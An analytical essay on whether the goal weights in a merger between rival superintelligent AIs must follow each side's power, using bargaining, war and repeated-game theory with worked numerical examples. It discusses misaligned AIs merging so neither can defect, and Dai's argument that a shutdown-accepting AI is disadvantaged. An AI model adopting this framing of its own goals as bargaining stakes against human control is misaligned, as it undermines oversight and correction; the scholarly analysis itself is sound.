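# Whether only weights that follow power can hold a merger of rival AIs together

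## Merging rival AIs by weight, and the argument that the weights must follow power

In writing about conflict between advanced AI systems, a merger replaces two or more agents with one that pursues a weighted combination of their goals. Its proponents offer it as an alternative to war. If two superintelligent systems (AIs far more capable than any human) have incompatible goals and could seriously harm each other, they might do better to build a joint successor, hand it everything they own, and shut down. They would have to agree on how much each side's goals count in the successor. One common answer is that the goals must count in proportion to each side's power, because if the weaker side gets more than that, the stronger side will renegotiate or overturn the merger. Economists, political scientists and philosophers asked much the same question about treaties and constitutions long before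 anyone asked it about machines.

The proposal goes back at least to July 2008, when the computer engineer Wei Dai posted *trade or merge?* to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. Dai (2008) started with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these losses but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a firm don't pursue its owners' aims. Dai thought two AIs could merge without agency costs. They would build a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, which assign higher numbers to outcomes an agent prefers, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The original AIs would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI had the agreed function, which Dai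 considered much easier than verifying what code an existing AI runs. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

The successor maximises w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utility functions and w₁ and w₂ are the merger weights, which add up to 1.

The best-known illustration comes from "The Hour I First Believed", a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, quotes the passage on its page about "values handshakes", a name for mergers of this kind. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in Andromeda build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two meet in the middle. A war could destroy either AI, and both would use resources on weapons that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left so weak that a third party could destroy it,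 and the loser might wreck everything before it was defeated. There is also little point in fighting if both can predict who would win. Alexander supposes that if the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning and both sides know it, they might rewrite themselves as one agent that turns the universe into paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

They could also divide the territory. Alexander objects that some resources may suit one product better than the other, and that a merged agent can present a united front to outsiders. To illustrate the first point, suppose they have a tonne each of two ores. The first can yield two units of paperclips or one of thumbtacks, and the second can yield one of paperclips or two of thumbtacks. If each side takes half of each ore, each ends up with 1.5 units of its product. If a single agent puts each ore to its better use, each side gets 2. Two separate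 owners could reach the same result by trading ores, but they would incur the costs of trade that Dai listed.

The idea still appears in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario in which an American and a Chinese AI, both with goals their makers never intended, join in something like a corporate merger so that neither can defect. Their merger is looser than Dai's version, since they mix hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems and no formula combines their goals. In his later *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs that can merge would have no reason to keep the peace among themselves through law, so humans could not count on that law to protect them. He also argued that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could probably not merge with one that doesn't,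 which would put the safer system at a competitive disadvantage.

### A weight is not a share

Alexander's 60-40 mix, which describes what happens to the universe, is not in general the same as Dai's weighted average, which describes the new agent's objective.

In a simple case, the successor divides a resource of size 1 between the goals of two parties, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. It devotes x to the first party's goals and 1 − x to the second's. If both utilities are linear (twice the resource is worth twice as much), the successor maximises 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), which equals 0.4 + 0.2x. This increases with x, so the successor devotes the whole resource to the first party's goals.

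If both utilities are logarithmic, each extra bit of resource is worth less the more a party already has. The successor shifts resources to the first party until the last bit has the same weighted value for both. This happens when 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), so the first party's share, x, is 0.6, the same as its weight. With square-root utilities, whose returns diminish more slowly, the condition becomes 0.6/√x = 0.4/√(1 − x), which gives x = 9/13, or about 69%.

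| Utility of a share x | First party's share at weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weight that would give the first party 60% |
|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 100% | none that singles it out |
| x^0.9 (nearly linear) | 98% | 0.51 |
| √x | 69% | 0.55 |
| log x | 60% | 0.60 |

No weights single out a 60-40 division. At weights of exactly 0.5 each, the linear successor is indifferent between all divisions, so 60-40 is only one of its optimal choices. If the first party's weight is above 0.5, the successor gives that party everything.

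In the ore example, which is built around Alexander's own reason for merging, a 60-40 weighting would give a 50-50 outcome if utilities are linear. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a tonne of the first ore is worth 1.2 to the successor as paperclips and 0.4 as thumbtacks, while a tonne of the second is worth 0.6 as paperclips and 0.8 as thumbtacks. The successor therefore makes paperclips from the first ore and thumbtacks from the second, and each party gets 2 units. Any weights between one third and two thirds give the same result.

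The second problem is the scale of the numbers. Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change the preferences it represents, as Johannes Treutlein points out in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of compromise between agents in distant parts of the universe. In the square-root case, doubling all of the second party's utilities cuts the first party's share from 69% to 36%, although neither party's preferences have changed. Weights therefore mean nothing until the parties agree on a common scale. They could set the scale by a rule, such as giving all the utility functions the same variance, but Treutlein argues against this because maximising the resulting sum can leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal. For the same reason, according to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), theorists don't usually count maximising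 the sum of utilities as a solution to a bargaining problem. Treutlein advises the parties to choose an outcome on the Pareto frontier (the set of outcomes where no party can do better without another doing worse) first, and then work out the weights that lead to it.

Within two months of his first post, Dai found a version of the problem. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined one AI that wants at least 60% of the universe as paperclips and another that wants at least 60% as staples. Each has utility 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. A successor that adds the two utility functions will pursue whichever goal is likelier to succeed, even if the margin is tiny, and drop the other. The AI with the worse odds can predict this and will refuse to merge. A coin toss would help, and Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, allows a jointly built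 machine to make one random draw at the start and then follow whichever policy is drawn. But if the parties want that draw to be 60-40, they have to specify the odds themselves, because no pair of weights singles them out.

Disagreement about facts makes merging harder. Dai's other example is a safe with a combination lock. Two AIs have different guesses at the combination, and each is 90% sure of its own. The contents are worth 3 and a try costs 2, so each AI would try its guess alone, expecting contents worth 2.7 on average. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance. It expects only 1.35 from a try, less than the cost, so it leaves the safe shut. Critch showed, as a general result, that one fixed pair of weights doesn't work for parties with different beliefs. To leave no joint gain unused, a machine has to judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs,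 and over time give more priority to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. So even weights that both parties would want at the start can be wrong later.

People who say a merger should be 60-40 are nearly always talking about who gets what. The rest of the argument therefore uses shares, meaning the portion of the divisible resource that serves each party's goals, whatever weights produce that division.

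### The realist argument

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, gives about the plainest statement of the view that power must set the terms. He imagines two ideologies racing to control the first general AI, each with a 50% chance of getting there first. One wants to preserve wild ecosystems, and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats have to go. If complete victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, fighting on is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists care more about some animals than others, and a compromise that spares what they care about most might be worth 60 to both sides. Tomasik notes that an agent would rather gamble if its returns increase with scale, so that half the matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. He bases the terms of the compromise on each side's chance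 of winning if the fight went on. He counts a side's potential to grow as well as its present resources, and he cites James Fearon, a political scientist who studied why states go to war. Tomasik writes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", even though people may feel that everyone deserves an equal say.

Views of this sort go by the name "realist", after the school of thought in international relations on which terms between states reflect what each could take by force. Applied to mergers, and with stability as the reason, the argument goes like this:

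1. No authority stands above the two agents, so nobody will punish the one that breaks their agreement.
2. Without such an authority, a party keeps an agreement only while it expects at least as much from keeping it as from breaking it.
3. What a party can expect from breaking the agreement is what it can expect from a fight, and that depends on its power.
4. A party whose share falls short of its power therefore gains by breaking the agreement, or by threatening to until the other side gives way.
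5. The shares add up to 1, and so do the chances of winning. Whenever one party holds more than its power, the other holds less.

Conclusion: a merger lasts only if the shares follow power.

Power here means a party's chance of winning a fight, written p. A party also loses something by fighting, written c, so its expected payoff without an agreement, called its breakdown payoff, is p − c. An agent with a 60% chance of winning that would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the resource by fighting has a breakdown payoff of 0.5.

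Dai touched on the first premise in 2008. Minds that can't merge could instead all modify themselves to pursue the same combined goal, with a trusted third party checking that everyone had done it. But he suspected that this process would stop once only two blocs were left, because there would be no third party to check them. Two rival superintelligences have no third party from the start.

"Follow" in the conclusion can mean two things. On the strong reading, only shares equal to power last, so if the odds are 60-40, a 60-40 division will hold and a 50-50 one will eventually fail. Shares set this way are power-tracking. On the weak reading, only shares within limits set by power last, and inside those limits other things, such as fairness, convention or bargaining skill, can settle the terms. The two readings differ at step 4, over whether a party compares its share with p or with p − c.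 Scholars of war have worked out how much room this difference leaves in the case of states. Tomasik's text can support either reading. "Necessarily weighted by power" suggests the strong one, but he also says only that negotiators should end up roughly at each side's chance of winning, and that those with more power get more of what they want.

Alexander was less strict about the weights. He has the two AIs merge in proportion to their strength, "or chance of military victory, or whatever". Issawiki's notes on his post *The Hour I First Believed* quote a further remark, that strong agents might give weaker ones extra weight because they themselves could have been the weak ones. The notes add that this may not be simple, since it isn't clear which imagined starting position the agents should reason from.

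### Signing and keeping

An agreement between rivals has to meet two conditions. Under the entry constraint, each party must expect to do at least as well by signing as by refusing. Under the compliance constraint, each party must expect, at every later time, to do at least as well by keeping the agreement as by breaking it.

Dai's staple-maker illustrates the entry constraint by refusing to join a successor that will make only paperclips. The same constraint underlies Critch's warning that two sides will build separate, competing AI systems instead of a jointly owned one if the terms aren't attractive enough to both.

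An agent can gain by signing a deal and later gain by breaking it. Suppose the agent with a breakdown payoff of 0.5 signs for a share of 0.6, and its chance of winning later rises to 0.8. At the same cost of fighting, breaking the deal would now bring it 0.7, so it would no longer keep the deal. An agent can also have reason to keep a deal it should have refused. The same agent would turn down an offer of 0.45. But if it had somehow accepted and given up so much of its strength that its chance of winning fell to 0.3, breaking the deal would bring it only 0.2, so it would keep the deal.

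The realist argument shifts between the entry constraint and the compliance constraint. Tomasik's claim is mostly about entry, or where negotiators will settle given what each could get by fighting on. The claim that a merger out of line with power will be overturned is about compliance. Steps 2 to 4 are about breaking an agreement, but in step 3 people tend to use the chance of winning from before anybody signed, like the 60% in Alexander's story. By the time anyone could break a merger, the assets may already belong to the successor. What either parent could then win in a fight, and whether a parent still exists to start one, depends on how they built the successor and in what order they handed things over.

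## Which divisions hold while the balance of power stays the same

In the simplest case, two agents, A and B, divide a resource of size 1, and each side's chance of winning a fight stays the same after they sign. A party then gets the same payoff from breaking the agreement as from refusing it, so the entry and compliance constraints are the same. The remaining dispute is over step 4 of the realist argument, which assumes that a party gains by breaking the deal if its share is below its power.

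In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) worked out when a division holds. He asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things that both sides would rather keep. In his model, the winner takes everything, and p is A's chance of winning. Fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, whoever wins. If utilities are linear, A's expected payoff from fighting is p − cA and B's is 1 − p − cB.

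If A's share under an agreement is x, A does better by keeping the agreement when x is above p − cA. B holds 1 − x and does better by keeping it when 1 − x is above 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being below p + cB. Neither side gains by fighting when

p − cA ≤ x ≤ p + cB.

An agreement is self-enforcing if every party keeps it out of self-interest, with no outside enforcer. The self-enforcing range is the set of divisions that no party gains by breaking. Its width is cA + cB, whatever the balance of power.

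Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning and each side would lose 0.1 of the total by fighting. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 then holds. An equal split only just holds, because A expects 0.5 whether it keeps the split or fights, even though B has only 0.4 of the power. In Fearon's own example, two people divide $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31.

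Step 4 is therefore wrong as it stands. A party gains by breaking the agreement only if its power exceeds its share by more than it would lose by fighting. Threats fail for the same reason. An agent with a share of 0.55 could threaten war unless it gets 0.6, but war would bring it only 0.5, and the other side can work that out.

The weak reading of the realist conclusion still holds, because the balance of power limits which divisions can last. If A's chance of winning were 0.9 and the costs were the same, A would need a share of at least 0.8, so an equal split would fail.

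### How much room the costs leave

Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what the sides are fighting over. Two states with little to gain from a war have high costs in his sense even if the war would do little damage. This supports the strong reading when the prize is enormous. Two AIs fighting for control of everything might each lose only a hundredth of its value, and then A's share would have to be between 0.59 and 0.61. The costs could also be large, for the reasons Alexander gave, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

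The shape of the utility functions can matter more than the costs of war. Fearon notes that risk-averse sides have a range of acceptable deals even if war costs nothing. With square-root utilities, a 0.6 chance of everything is worth the same to A as a certain share of 0.36, since the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. In the same way, B's 0.4 chance is worth a certain share of 0.16. Both sides would then accept any split that gives A between 0.36 and 0.84.

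If utility rises with the square of the share, as it does for the agents with increasing returns that Tomasik mentions, no division holds, because the two sides together would need more than 100%. A would need at least 77% to give up a 0.6 chance of everything, and B would need at least 63% to give up its 0.4 chance.

| Assumptions, with A's chance of winning at 0.6 | A's share in the self-enforcing range |
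|---|---|
| Linear utility, costs of 0.1 each | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Linear utility, costs of 0.01 each | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Linear utility, costs of 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| Linear utility, costs of 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Square-root utility, no costs | 0.36 to 0.84 |
| Utility equal to the square of the share, no costs | none |

Fearon sets aside the case in the last row. He compares a leader who likes such gambles to a compulsive gambler who would keep betting until he lost the state. Because leaders normally want to hold on to territory and power, he thinks few have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception. That reasoning doesn't obviously apply to an AI, whose goals might have increasing returns.

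The range can also shrink because the sides disagree about the odds. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.5. At costs of 0.1 each, A wants at least 0.6 and B wants at least 0.4, so exactly one division is left. If either side is any more optimistic, no division satisfies both. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but it couldn't prove its strength just by announcing it, and explaining the plan would have made the plan less likely to work. Alexander's story avoids this problem by assuming that both AIs know the odds. Superintelligent agents might estimate the odds better than states do, but each would still have reasons to hide what it could do.

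An advantage to striking first narrows the range of divisions that hold. Fearon writes pf for A's chance of winning if A attacks first and ps for its chance if B does. A keeps the peace only if its share is at least pf − cA, and B only if A's share is at most ps + cB. If A would win with probability 0.7 by attacking first and 0.5 by defending, costs of 0.1 each leave one self-enforcing division, at 0.6. This matches the strong reading exactly, but only because the costs are equal. If they were 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B, the only self-enforcing division would be 0.65, which is more than A's power. With the same costs, a bigger first-strike advantage would leave no self-enforcing division, even though both sides would still prefer many divisions to war.

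Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often eliminated the bargaining range. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range and make other problems harder to solve. No comparable historical record exists for AIs.

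The cost of staying ready for war also narrows the range. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that many models leave out the cost of the forces that deter an attack, and that states may prefer a war to paying that cost forever. In the 0.6 example, suppose each side must spend 0.05 of the resource on deterrence while the agreement lasts, and a war would end that spending. A's share then has to lie between 0.55 and 0.65. If each side must spend 0.1, A's share has to be exactly 0.6.

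### When neither side knows what a war would cost the other

The best support for the strong reading comes from an earlier model by the same political scientist. In Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), two states start from an existing division and take turns proposing changes to it. Either can accept a proposal, reject it and make another, or attack. Both know each side's chance of winning.

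If both also know the costs, they never fight. A state is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than accept the existing division, and at most one of the two can be. If neither is dissatisfied, the division stays the same, because neither can credibly threaten to fight. If one is, the other offers it just enough that it no longer prefers fighting. Suppose A holds 0.4 and has a 0.6 chance of winning at a cost of 0.1. A expects 0.5 from fighting, so B offers it 0.5, and A accepts. A realist who expects a lopsided deal to be renegotiated is right in this case, but A's new share is still 0.1 less than its power of 0.6.

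Powell then lets each state be unsure of the other's costs. In his worked example, each thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A satisfied state now has to choose between conceding more than necessary and risking an attack. If the gap between A's power and its existing share is 0.1, B concedes nothing unless its own cost of fighting is above 0.8, and accepts a 10% risk that A really would attack. Averaged over everything B's cost might be, the probability of war is

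|p − q| − |p − q|²

where q is A's existing share. This holds for gaps up to one half, and beyond that the probability stays at 1/4. It is 0 when shares match power, 9% when the gap is 0.1, and 21% when the gap is 0.3. Powell shows that the risk is lowest when the division matches what force would bring, whatever the states believe about each other's costs, as long as neither likes to gamble.

Two agents who can't tell what a war would cost each other are safest if they divide things by power, and the danger of war usually grows as they move away from that division. This partly supports the realist, because it gives the agents a prudent reason to divide by power, but it falls well short of showing that other divisions can't last. In Powell's example, a gap of 0.1 between the division and the balance of power leads to war 9% of the time.

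Other divisions can be just as safe as one that matches power. In the worked example, matching power is the only safe choice because a state might have no costs of war. Powell notes that the probability of war is zero whenever the gap between power and shares is smaller than the lowest cost either state could have. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning and both agents know that war would cost each of them at least 0.1, a 55-45 split is as stable as a 60-40 one.

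The result also depends on how the bargaining works. Powell discusses an earlier model of Fearon's in which one state imposes a new division and the other can only accept it or fight. In that model, the probability of war doesn't vary with the balance of power. The statistical studies that Powell reviews have conflicting results on whether an even balance of power makes war more or less likely. He suspects this is because they didn't control for the existing division between the states, which he says he has no good way to measure. His own model has two states whose power never changes, and the terms they agree on don't make either of them stronger.

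### Repeated dealings and surprise grabs

A party can break an agreement without declaring war by quietly taking more than its share and facing the consequences later. To model this, suppose the resource yields 1 in every period and each party weights the next period by δ relative to the present one. A party that values the future almost as much as the present has a δ close to 1. A period is the time the victim takes to notice a grab and respond, so δ also rises if the parties watch each other closely, which shortens the period.

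A grab brings the cheater d for one period. The agreement then collapses, and from the next period on the cheater gets its breakdown payoff, v. On average it gets (1 − δ)d + δv per period, so it keeps the terms if

x ≥ (1 − δ)d + δv

where x is its share. Suppose a grab brings 0.9 and δ is 0.95. In the example with costs of 0.1 each, A's breakdown payoff is 0.5, so A needs at least 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.52. B's is 0.3, so B needs 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33. A's share can therefore be between 0.52 and 0.67. The equal split, which only just held before, no longer does. If fighting cost each side 0.15, the range would run from about 0.47 to 0.72 and the equal split would hold again.

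| Weight on the future, δ | A's share in the self-enforcing range | Does 60-40 hold? |
|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | nearly 0.50 to 0.70 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.52 to 0.67 | yes |
| 0.90 | 0.54 to 0.64 | yes |
| 0.82 | 0.572 to 0.592 | no |
| 0.80 | 0.58 only | no |
| below 0.80 | none | no |

When patience falls below 0.8, no division holds. The realist's 60-40 division, which tracks power, already fails below about 0.83, where some divisions that give the weaker side more still hold. B has more to gain from a grab, which would raise its payoff to 0.9 from 0.3 at breakdown, compared with 0.5 for A. An impatient B therefore needs a larger premium over its breakdown payoff to keep to the deal.

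The general result behind this kind of calculation is the folk theorem, which concerns games that the same players repeat forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, start from each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as it can. Under the theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than that. Everyone does their part until somebody cheats, and then the others hold the cheater to its minimax payoff. If the players care enough about the future, the one-time gain from cheating isn't worth the later loss.

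The others must be willing to carry out the threat. In an earlier version by the economist James Friedman, the players respond to cheating by going back to what they would do if they met only once. The grab calculation follows that pattern, with breakdown as the fallback. Fudenberg and Maskin prove a stronger version for two players. After any cheating, the players hold each other to their minimax payoffs for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement. If either player shirks the punishment, it starts again. Cooperation can also appear suddenly as patience rises. In one of their examples, the players can't cooperate at all when δ is below one half, but many cooperative outcomes become possible when it reaches one half.

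For patient agents, power therefore limits the outcome only by determining what each can get after a breakdown. In the example, any value strictly between 0.5 and 0.7 can last, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over another. The parties might pick 0.6 because it matches their power, or 0.55 because they think it's fair.

Repetition can fail to help, though, if both players know which round will be the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. Fudenberg and Maskin note that a small chance that a player is irrational can restore cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

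Surprise attacks are a more serious problem when agents can destroy each other, because nobody may be left to retaliate. Fearon's example is two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and each prefers leaving the other alone to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, however patient they are, because the victim can't punish the attacker. If a grab of 0.9 were permanent, each side would need a share of 0.9 to leave the other alone, and no division could satisfy both.

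### Renegotiating after a betrayal

Suppose A grabs 0.9 and B is supposed to respond with war. War would hurt them both, so they have a reason to settle. If A expects a settlement, the threat of war won't deter it.

How much this matters depends on the settlement. Suppose that after a grab the two bargain as in Powell's model with known costs. If A makes the grab, B holds 0.1 and could expect 0.3 from a war, so A concedes 0.3 and keeps 0.7. With δ at 0.95, the grab is worth 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.71 to A. If B makes the grab instead, it has to concede A's breakdown payoff of 0.5 and keeps 0.5, so the grab is worth 0.52 to B. A would need a share of at least 0.71 not to grab, and B at least 0.52. These add up to more than the whole resource, so no division holds, including 60-40.

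The cheater does so well here because it keeps everything the two save by avoiding war. If the victim got those savings instead, the same range of divisions as before would hold. B would be on guard after the grab, so A couldn't surprise it again. B could then demand reparations that lower A's average payoff to 0.5, which is no worse for A than fighting, and raise B's to 0.5. B would have no reason to let A off early. As in the original calculation, A would need a share of 0.52 to stay honest and B would need 0.33. The balance of power doesn't determine which settlement the parties will expect.

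Farrell and Maskin turned this idea into a test in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player gains by abandoning alone, and it specifies how play continues after every possible history, including after somebody cheats. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never both strictly prefer one of its continuations to another. A plan to cooperate until someone cheats and then punish each other forever fails the test, since both players would rather go back to cooperating.

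They show that, for patient players, an outcome passes if each player can be punished in a suitable way. While one is being punished, the most it can get by resisting must be less than its payoff under the agreement, and the other must do at least as well as under the agreement. The reparations to B fit this description, but the theorem covers only quarrels that both sides survive and can repeat, not a war that eliminates one of them.

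How much the test rules out depends on the game:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, it rules out nothing that the folk theorem allows. The cheater cooperates for a while as the victim takes advantage of it, and then both go back to the agreement.
- When two identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each needs more than a ninth of the maximum joint profit.
- When they compete on price, each needs almost a third. A firm can always undercut its rival slightly, so it's hard to punish a firm while the other one profits.
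- In a variant of stone-paper-scissors, the players can sustain nothing better than they would get from a single encounter.

The minimum share depends on how easily each firm can punish the other without hurting itself. It is about three times as high in one kind of competition as in the other, even though the two firms have equal power in both.

The stone-paper-scissors case is unusual. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that nearly every two-player game with finitely many moves has a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that wastes nothing, provided the players are patient enough. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in one step of Farrell and Maskin's own proof and gave a correct proof with slightly more demanding conditions. Farrell and Maskin think the weak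 test is too lenient, because the players might switch to a different agreement. Their stronger test also requires that no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium be better for both players, but some games have no equilibrium that passes it. Economists still disagree about the right test, and *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes the problem as a longstanding challenge.

### A lottery in place of a war

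Some disputes have no division that both sides prefer to fighting, as with the agents whose utility rises with the square of their share. The two sides could still avoid the costs of a war by drawing lots, with the same odds of winning as they would have in the war. Fearon suggests lotteries for issues that can't be divided, and mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used them to allocate construction contracts among families.

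Dai gives an example of an agreement that fails. Country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. If they could enforce agreements, they could settle the matter by rolling a ten-sided die and save the money. Without enforcement, if A loses the roll, it still has its army and its 0.9 chance of winning, so it attacks anyway. B would then fall with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, compared with 0.9 if it had fought, so it has no reason to agree to the roll.

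Powell's 2006 article makes the same point about indivisible issues in general. There is always a lottery that both sides prefer to war, because it gives them the same chances without the losses of fighting. But they can't commit to accepting the result. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves the parties the expense of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

A division decided by a draw holds only if what each side has afterward is within the self-enforcing range. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight and fighting costs each side 0.1, A's share must be between 0.5 and 0.7. A single draw for everything leaves A with 1 or 0, so whoever loses the draw will fight. A draw that gives A either 0.5 or 0.7 would hold.

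Drawing lots every period can also work, because the loser can still win future draws. Suppose A wins each period's whole yield with probability 0.6. After losing a draw, A gets nothing now and expects 0.6 per period later, which is worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 on average when δ is 0.95. Grabbing 0.9 and then falling back on its breakdown payoff is worth 0.52, so A accepts the loss. B also accepts a loss, since doing so is worth 0.38 and grabbing is worth 0.33. This arrangement holds whenever δ is at least 0.9. It probably explains why lotteries can work for construction contracts, which come up repeatedly.

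Repeated draws wouldn't help Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, since neither has any use for a share below 60%. They need a single draw after which the loser can't attack, perhaps because each has checked the other's source code to confirm that it will accept the result.

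## What happens to an agreement when the balance of power shifts

Suppose A and B agree to a 60-40 split when A has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight. A's chance later rises to 0.8, perhaps because it has built a better weapon or gained control of more computing hardware. Each side would still use up 0.1 in a fight, so A can now expect 0.7 from fighting and only 0.6 from the deal. It no longer has a reason to keep the deal, even though the split matched power exactly when they signed.

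B now expects only 0.1 from a fight, so it would rather give way than resist as long as it keeps more than that. The self-enforcing range for A's share has moved up to between 0.7 and 0.9. The two can settle anywhere in that range without a war, depending on how they bargain. In Powell's 1996 model with known costs, B would offer 0.7 and A would accept. If A could make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it would ask for 0.9. If they split the savings from avoiding war equally, they would settle at 0.8, the share that tracks power.

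The realist's fourth step is sound in this case, since A gains by breaking the deal that matched power at signing, or by threatening to. But a 70-30 split would have survived, even though it didn't match power at signing. B would have held 0.3 at the start, as much as it could expect from a fight, and A would have held 0.7 after the shift, as much as it could expect from a fight then.

More generally, a fixed share for A holds throughout if it is at least A's highest chance of winning minus A's cost, and at most A's lowest chance plus B's cost. Such a share exists whenever power swings by no more than the sum of the two costs, here 0.2. If A's chance had risen only to 0.7, any share from 0.6 to 0.7 would have lasted, including the original 60-40 split. If it had risen to 0.85, no fixed share would have held both before and after. Surprise grabs shrink the range of shares that hold. If either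 side can grab 0.9 for one period and δ is 0.95, the range is 0.52–0.67 before the shift and 0.71–0.86 after it, so the two ranges no longer meet.

### Weights that move late and only part of the way

Economists have a theory of how an agreement should adjust when no court will enforce it and the parties' alternatives keep changing. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall developed a version for wages in 1988. A worker wants steady pay but can leave when wages elsewhere rise, and the firm can hire someone else when they fall. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) applies the idea to village households that insure each other through gifts and loans. A household with a good harvest is supposed to help one with a bad harvest, but it may do better by keeping its crop, and the village has limited ways to punish it.

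In the best agreement the households can sustain, each pattern of harvests has a range of weights that keeps every household in the arrangement. If the current weights are inside that range, they don't change. If they are outside it, they move only to the nearest edge, because moving further would make consumption less steady and waste some of the benefit of insurance. Strictly, the rule applies to the ratio of the households' marginal utilities, meaning how much each values a little more consumption. An agent that maximises w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ keeps that ratio constant as long as its weights are constant, so the theory covers merger weights too.

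Here is the rule applied to A and B, with A's chance of winning in place of the harvest. The ranges come from the linear example and assume that each side expects the current balance of power to last. They would be wider if the parties were risk-averse, and their edges would shift if the parties foresaw changes in that balance.

| Time | A's chance of winning | Self-enforcing range | A's share if it moves only to the nearest edge | A's share if it tracks power |
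|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The first rise in A's power does not change its share. The second raises its share by half as much as strict tracking would have. When A's chance falls back to 0.6 at time 4, A keeps the extra 0.1, so its share is 0.7, though the same balance of power earlier gave it 0.6.

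If power swings little enough, the weights eventually stop moving. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, an early version of work that the economist Narayana Kocherlakota published in 1996, proves this for two people who share risk. If at least one fully efficient division is self-enforcing, every efficient agreement ends up at such a division, and in the long run the parties' inability to commit makes no difference. In the example, if A's chance only ever moved between 0.6 and 0.75, a share that started at 0.6 would rise once to 0.65 and stay there.

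Ligon and colleagues tested their model on data from three Indian villages. It fully explained how households' consumption responded to changes in their income, but not how consumption was spread across households. This is some evidence that people without courts adjust their dealings in this late and partial way. It is weaker evidence about rivals who could destroy each other, because a household that leaves the arrangement loses only its insurance.

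### Why the weaker side might fight first

In all these cases the side that loses power gives way. If B can see the shift coming, it might prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Powell's 2006 article is about this problem. He was dissatisfied with models in which a state that knows its opponent's strength always prefers concessions to war, however large the concessions. In his view, these models give a strange account of the 1930s, when Britain became surer of what Hitler wanted and then chose to fight him. He thinks such wars often happen because the rising side can't commit to being moderate later.

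In the example, suppose B knows that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.8 next period and stay there. The resource yields 1 per period, so with δ at 0.95 the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If B fights now, it expects 0.3 per period, worth 6 in total. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole yield of 1 this period. If A then takes everything it can once it is stronger, B gets 0.1 per period from next period on, worth 0.95 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.9 today. Waiting is then worth at most 2.9 to B, less than the 6 from fighting, so B fights now. Together they lose 0.2 of the resource by fighting, although both would prefer some divisions to war.

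A would gladly promise to demand less, but after the shift B will accept anything above 0.1, so A will have no reason to keep its promise.

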